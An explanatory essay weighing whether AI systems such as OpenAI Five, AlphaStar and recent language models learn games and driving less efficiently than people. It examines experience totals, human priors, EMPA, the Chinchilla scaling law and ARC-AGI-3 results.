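The case that machines learn inefficiently often rests on a single ratio, such as 45,000 years of Dota for OpenAI Five against a few years for a professional. Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The systems needed about as much experience as they used.
2. People reach similar skill with far less.
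3. The two amounts of experience are comparable.
4. So the systems' learning algorithms are less efficient than whatever people use.

### How much experience the systems needed

Simulated play required only computing, and OpenAI used extra play to finish training sooner. Larger batches speed up learning, but with diminishing returns. In tests on roughly the first week of training, Berner and colleagues compared batches of 123,000 steps with batches of 983,000, the size used for Rerun. With the larger batches, the network needed about 2.5 times fewer updates to reach a given level of skill. Each update used eight times as many steps, so the network needed about 8 ÷ 2.5 = 3.2 times as much experience.

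If that ratio held for a whole run, Rerun would have needed about 1,250 to 2,200 years of experience, less than a third of its estimated 4,000 to 7,000, but training would have taken about five months instead of two. Larger batches seemed to help more as the network improved, so the reduction would probably have been smaller. Even 1,250 years is about 550 times the 20,000 hours that Brockman allowed for becoming a professional.

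OpenAI could not have saved much experience by reusing old games either, because its training method worked well only on fresh play. Data from a network about eight versions old, a delay of a few minutes, slowed learning considerably. Using each step of play two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and using it eight times could stop the network from ever becoming competent. Berner and colleagues measured speed in updates, so half the speed means twice as many updates, and two or three uses of each step would have saved at most a third of the experience. OpenAI used far more play than it had to, but this method probably needed at least a thousand years of it.

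### What people already know

People clearly need less practice at the game itself. Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, made a deliberately high estimate of human practice at StarCraft II. If professionals reached their level at 35, after playing 16 hours a day since birth, they would have had 23 years of practice. Bouchard put AlphaStar's self-play at 60,000 years, which is over 2,500 times as much. With the reconstructed total of 13,300 years, the ratio is about 580.

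It is harder to say whether the two amounts are comparable, because people start a new game with a great deal of relevant knowledge. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much this knowledge helps. They built a small game in which the player has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy, and they gave no instructions about the goal. They then changed how the game looked to make players' prior knowledge useless, but kept the layout and rules the same. A different group of 120 people played each version.

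| Version of the game | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| The same, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
| All of these cues hidden | 20 minutes | 40 |

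In the last version, people moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the route. So many gave up that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25.

The full game was too hard for the reinforcement learning systems of the time, so Dubey and colleagues tested one on a smaller game. It took about four million key presses, whether the game had its normal pictures or unfamiliar textures. People took about 3,000 with the normal pictures and 6,500 with the unfamiliar ones. The system therefore needed about 1,300 times as many key presses as people with the normal pictures, but only about 600 times as many with the unfamiliar ones. In further tests, the only change that slowed the system significantly was making similar things no longer look alike, which nearly doubled the number of steps it needed. Dubey and colleagues think this is because its type of network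 has a built-in assumption about visual similarity.

Hiding every visual cue made people about eleven times slower, a large effect but much smaller than the whole gap between people and machines. People still knew that things fall, what the arrow keys do and that games have goals.

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, tried the reverse and gave a program some of this more general knowledge. Their program, EMPA, starts with the ideas that the world consists of objects, that objects of one kind behave alike, that events happen when objects touch, and that some objects chase or avoid others. It learns a game by working out which rules best explain what has happened so far, using Bayes' rule:

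probability of the rules, given the play so far ∝ probability of that play under the rules × prior probability of the rules

EMPA gives every set of rules it can describe the same prior probability. With only ten kinds of object, there are more than 10^37 such sets. To narrow them down, it plans moves that bring together kinds of object it has not yet seen touch each other. It then chooses its actions by simulating what would happen next under the most probable rules.

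Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple games. They scored efficiency by how many levels a player completed and how many steps that took. EMPA came within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 games. DDQN, a deep reinforcement learning system, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 1,000 times less efficient on 45 of them. People saw only plain coloured blocks, with colours that varied from person to person, yet they generally finished within 1,000 actions. General ideas about objects and goals seem to help people a great deal, even without familiar pictures.

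Like OpenAI Five, EMPA did not have to interpret a screen, because it received a list of objects and their positions. Its possible rules also came from the same language that the designers used to write the games, an advantage that would be hard to give a Dota player. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work as well in a world that fits the program's assumptions less closely.

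### Counting the years before the first game

If earlier knowledge explains why people learn quickly, a fair comparison has to include the experience that produced that knowledge. The LessWrong essay that reconstructed AlphaStar's total makes this argument about driving. A teenager may practise for only about 30 hours, but has already spent nearly two decades learning how the world works.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replied in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that counting these years does not close the gap. He added 16 years of life to a teenager's 20 hours of driving practice and estimated that Waymo and Tesla had still needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data.

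That estimate depends on which miles count. The LessWrong essay gives about 200 million miles for Waymo's driverless cars and 10 billion for Tesla's customers using its supervised system. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is roughly 6.7 million and 330 million hours. Sixteen years at 16 waking hours a day is about 93,000 hours, so the ratios are about 70 for Waymo and 3,600 for Tesla. Patel's range fits Tesla's total but is too high for Waymo's real driving alone. Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles, which would raise its ratio. But neither company necessarily trains on every mile its cars drive.

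The gap between machines and people in the games also narrows when a person's whole life counts as experience. Cotra measures training in lifetimes, and by her count OpenAI Five had about 1,400 and AlphaStar about 420. On the same basis, Rerun had roughly 130 to 220. The most favourable figure for Rerun, 1,250 years with smaller batches, is about 40 lifetimes. The gap is still large, but much smaller than the ratio of 45,000 years to a few years.

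In a comment on the LessWrong essay, Byrnes agreed that comparing a teenager's 30 hours of driving with Waymo's data is misleading. As a fairer test, he proposed that a general learning algorithm spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then get 30 hours of driving. He argued that no known algorithm would pass, because otherwise someone would have used it instead of doing what Waymo and Tesla do.

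The essay's author disagreed in part. He gave about a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied real driving. That version would need more than 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's current onboard computer. But he agreed that researchers still lack some of the ideas needed to teach a machine the way people learn.

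Another reply is that evolution gave people their training before birth. Patel answers that the human genome holds only about three gigabytes, while the largest language models take up terabytes. He thinks evolution more likely supplied a good learning algorithm and good goals for it, and that people do most of their learning during life.

The genome's limited size is a stronger argument against inherited skills than against inherited concepts. EMPA's advantage came from a few general ideas, which take up far less space than a trained network. Even a network the size of OpenAI Five's, with about 160 million parameters, would need only about 0.6 gigabytes at four bytes per parameter. So the genome's size does not rule out a useful head start in games, although evolution could not have prepared anyone for Dota specifically.

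A similar dispute concerns language models. Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million words by adulthood, compared with tens to hundreds of trillions for a leading model. The LessWrong essay points out that children also see, hear and touch things. It estimates that a 12-year-old's eyes have delivered about 15 times as much information as a large collection of training text contains. Patel and Byrnes reply that people born without sight can be as intelligent as anyone else, so the quantity of visual data can't explain much.

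### Practice in imagination

Some of the gap in real experience comes from how systems practise. The LessWrong essay suggests that the brain plans or practises inside a learned model, as EfficientZero V2 and Dreamer 4 do. It also suggests that machines could need much less real experience if they used more computation on each piece of it.

Byrnes doubts that this makes the comparison with people any closer. AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, trained on about 40 million games against itself. Even if it could have learned the rules from 100 real games and simulated the rest internally, Byrnes would still want to know about the 40 million, because the system needed that much practice to become good. People also pay less attention to the world while they imagine a chess game, so imagined practice takes up part of a human lifetime rather than adding to it.

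Another commenter wondered whether people might run such simulations unconsciously, much faster than real life. If so, a person's total practice could amount to many more years than they have lived. Byrnes found this implausible but did not explain why in the exchange.

The useful measure depends on the purpose. The amount of real experience matters most for a robot that breaks when it falls, or a car driving among pedestrians. An estimate of how much computation training will take, such as Cotra's, also has to include practice inside a learned model. Moving some of OpenAI Five's practice from the game into such a model would reduce the reported total, but not necessarily the computation.

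### Learning a new game after broad training

Recent language models allow a different comparison because, like people, they start a new game with a great deal of knowledge. ARC-AGI-3, a test released in March 2026, puts a system in unfamiliar puzzle games without telling it the rules or the goal. The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number taken by people new to the same game, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). A score of 100% means completing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

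The best verified score by a leading model on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.51% in March to 7.78% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% in September with the test's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game. Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) reports that it scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness.

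Memory explains at least some of the difference a harness can make. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes tests in which an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, kept its reasoning between actions and condensed it when it grew too long. With these settings, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness.

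Zeng and colleagues used a method closer to EMPA's. In their harness, models wrote each game's rules as a program, checked the program against what happened, and used it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 together scored 99% on the public games. The researchers ran Opus first, repeated its weaker games with Fable and kept the higher score, so the result is somewhat better than a single attempt would give.

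A machine with enough earlier training can therefore learn some new games in about as few actions as a person. But the score does not count the text a model has read or the computation it uses between actions, and the puzzles are much simpler than Dota. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (November 2026), Patel still named quick mastery of unfamiliar video games as an important difference between people and current AI. The 62.7% score is consistent with such a difference, but the 99.9% score makes the difference much less clear for puzzles of this kind.

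### What follows about the algorithm

Even in a fair comparison, a large gap between machines and people would not prove that the algorithm was the cause, because larger models usually need less data to reach the same performance. The LessWrong essay estimates that the brain has about 150 trillion synapses, roughly 15 times the rumoured number of parameters in one of the largest language models.

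Patel used a well-known formula for language models, called the Chinchilla scaling law, to estimate how far this could go. The formula predicts a model's loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text, from its number of parameters N and the amount of training data D:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The other letters are constants that researchers fit to real training runs. Making N infinitely large removes the middle term, so less data is needed to reach the same loss. If the original run split its computation optimally between N and D, the data needed falls by a factor of (1 + β/α)^(1/β). With the published values of α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, that is about 8.5, close to Patel's rounded figure of ten. He concludes that size can't explain a difference of thousands or millions. But the formula describes networks that learn from text in the usual way, and it may not apply to brains or to systems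 that play Dota.

People who accept that a gap exists draw very different conclusions from it. Byrnes expects researchers to find a much better algorithm, and has guessed that one consumer graphics processor would be enough to train a human-level system from scratch. He bases that guess mainly on how much computation he thinks the brain does, and less on how little data it needs.

Bouchard also thinks something fundamental is missing, but concludes that general AI is far away. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* (2025) lists data efficiency among six problems that Bouchard thinks researchers must solve first, and argues that it is hard to predict how long this will take. In another post, Bouchard put the chance of general AI by the end of 2032 at well under one in 1,000, partly because language models had never produced a correct and original idea in any field. That is no longer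 true, because AI has since solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, in 88 hours, as Patel recounts in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026).

The LessWrong essay predicts that known methods, including learned models of the world, repeated use of old data and larger networks, will close most of the gap. Most of these methods require more computation, so the essay estimates that training general AI would take at least 1,000 times as much computation as the best consumer graphics processor could provide.

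The totals can't settle this disagreement. If people do learn from less experience, a better way of learning exists, but that gives little indication of how soon researchers will find it or how much computation it will need.

Inefficient learners can also be valuable because, as Patel pointed out in his June essay, a company can train a model once and spread the cost over billions of uses, whereas each person has to learn separately. How much this helps depends on how widely people use the system. OpenAI Five practiced for 45,000 years, but its 7,257 public games came to less than eight months of play at 45 minutes each.

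At the time, Patel left open whether systems that learn this inefficiently could do the research needed to fix it. By November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months.
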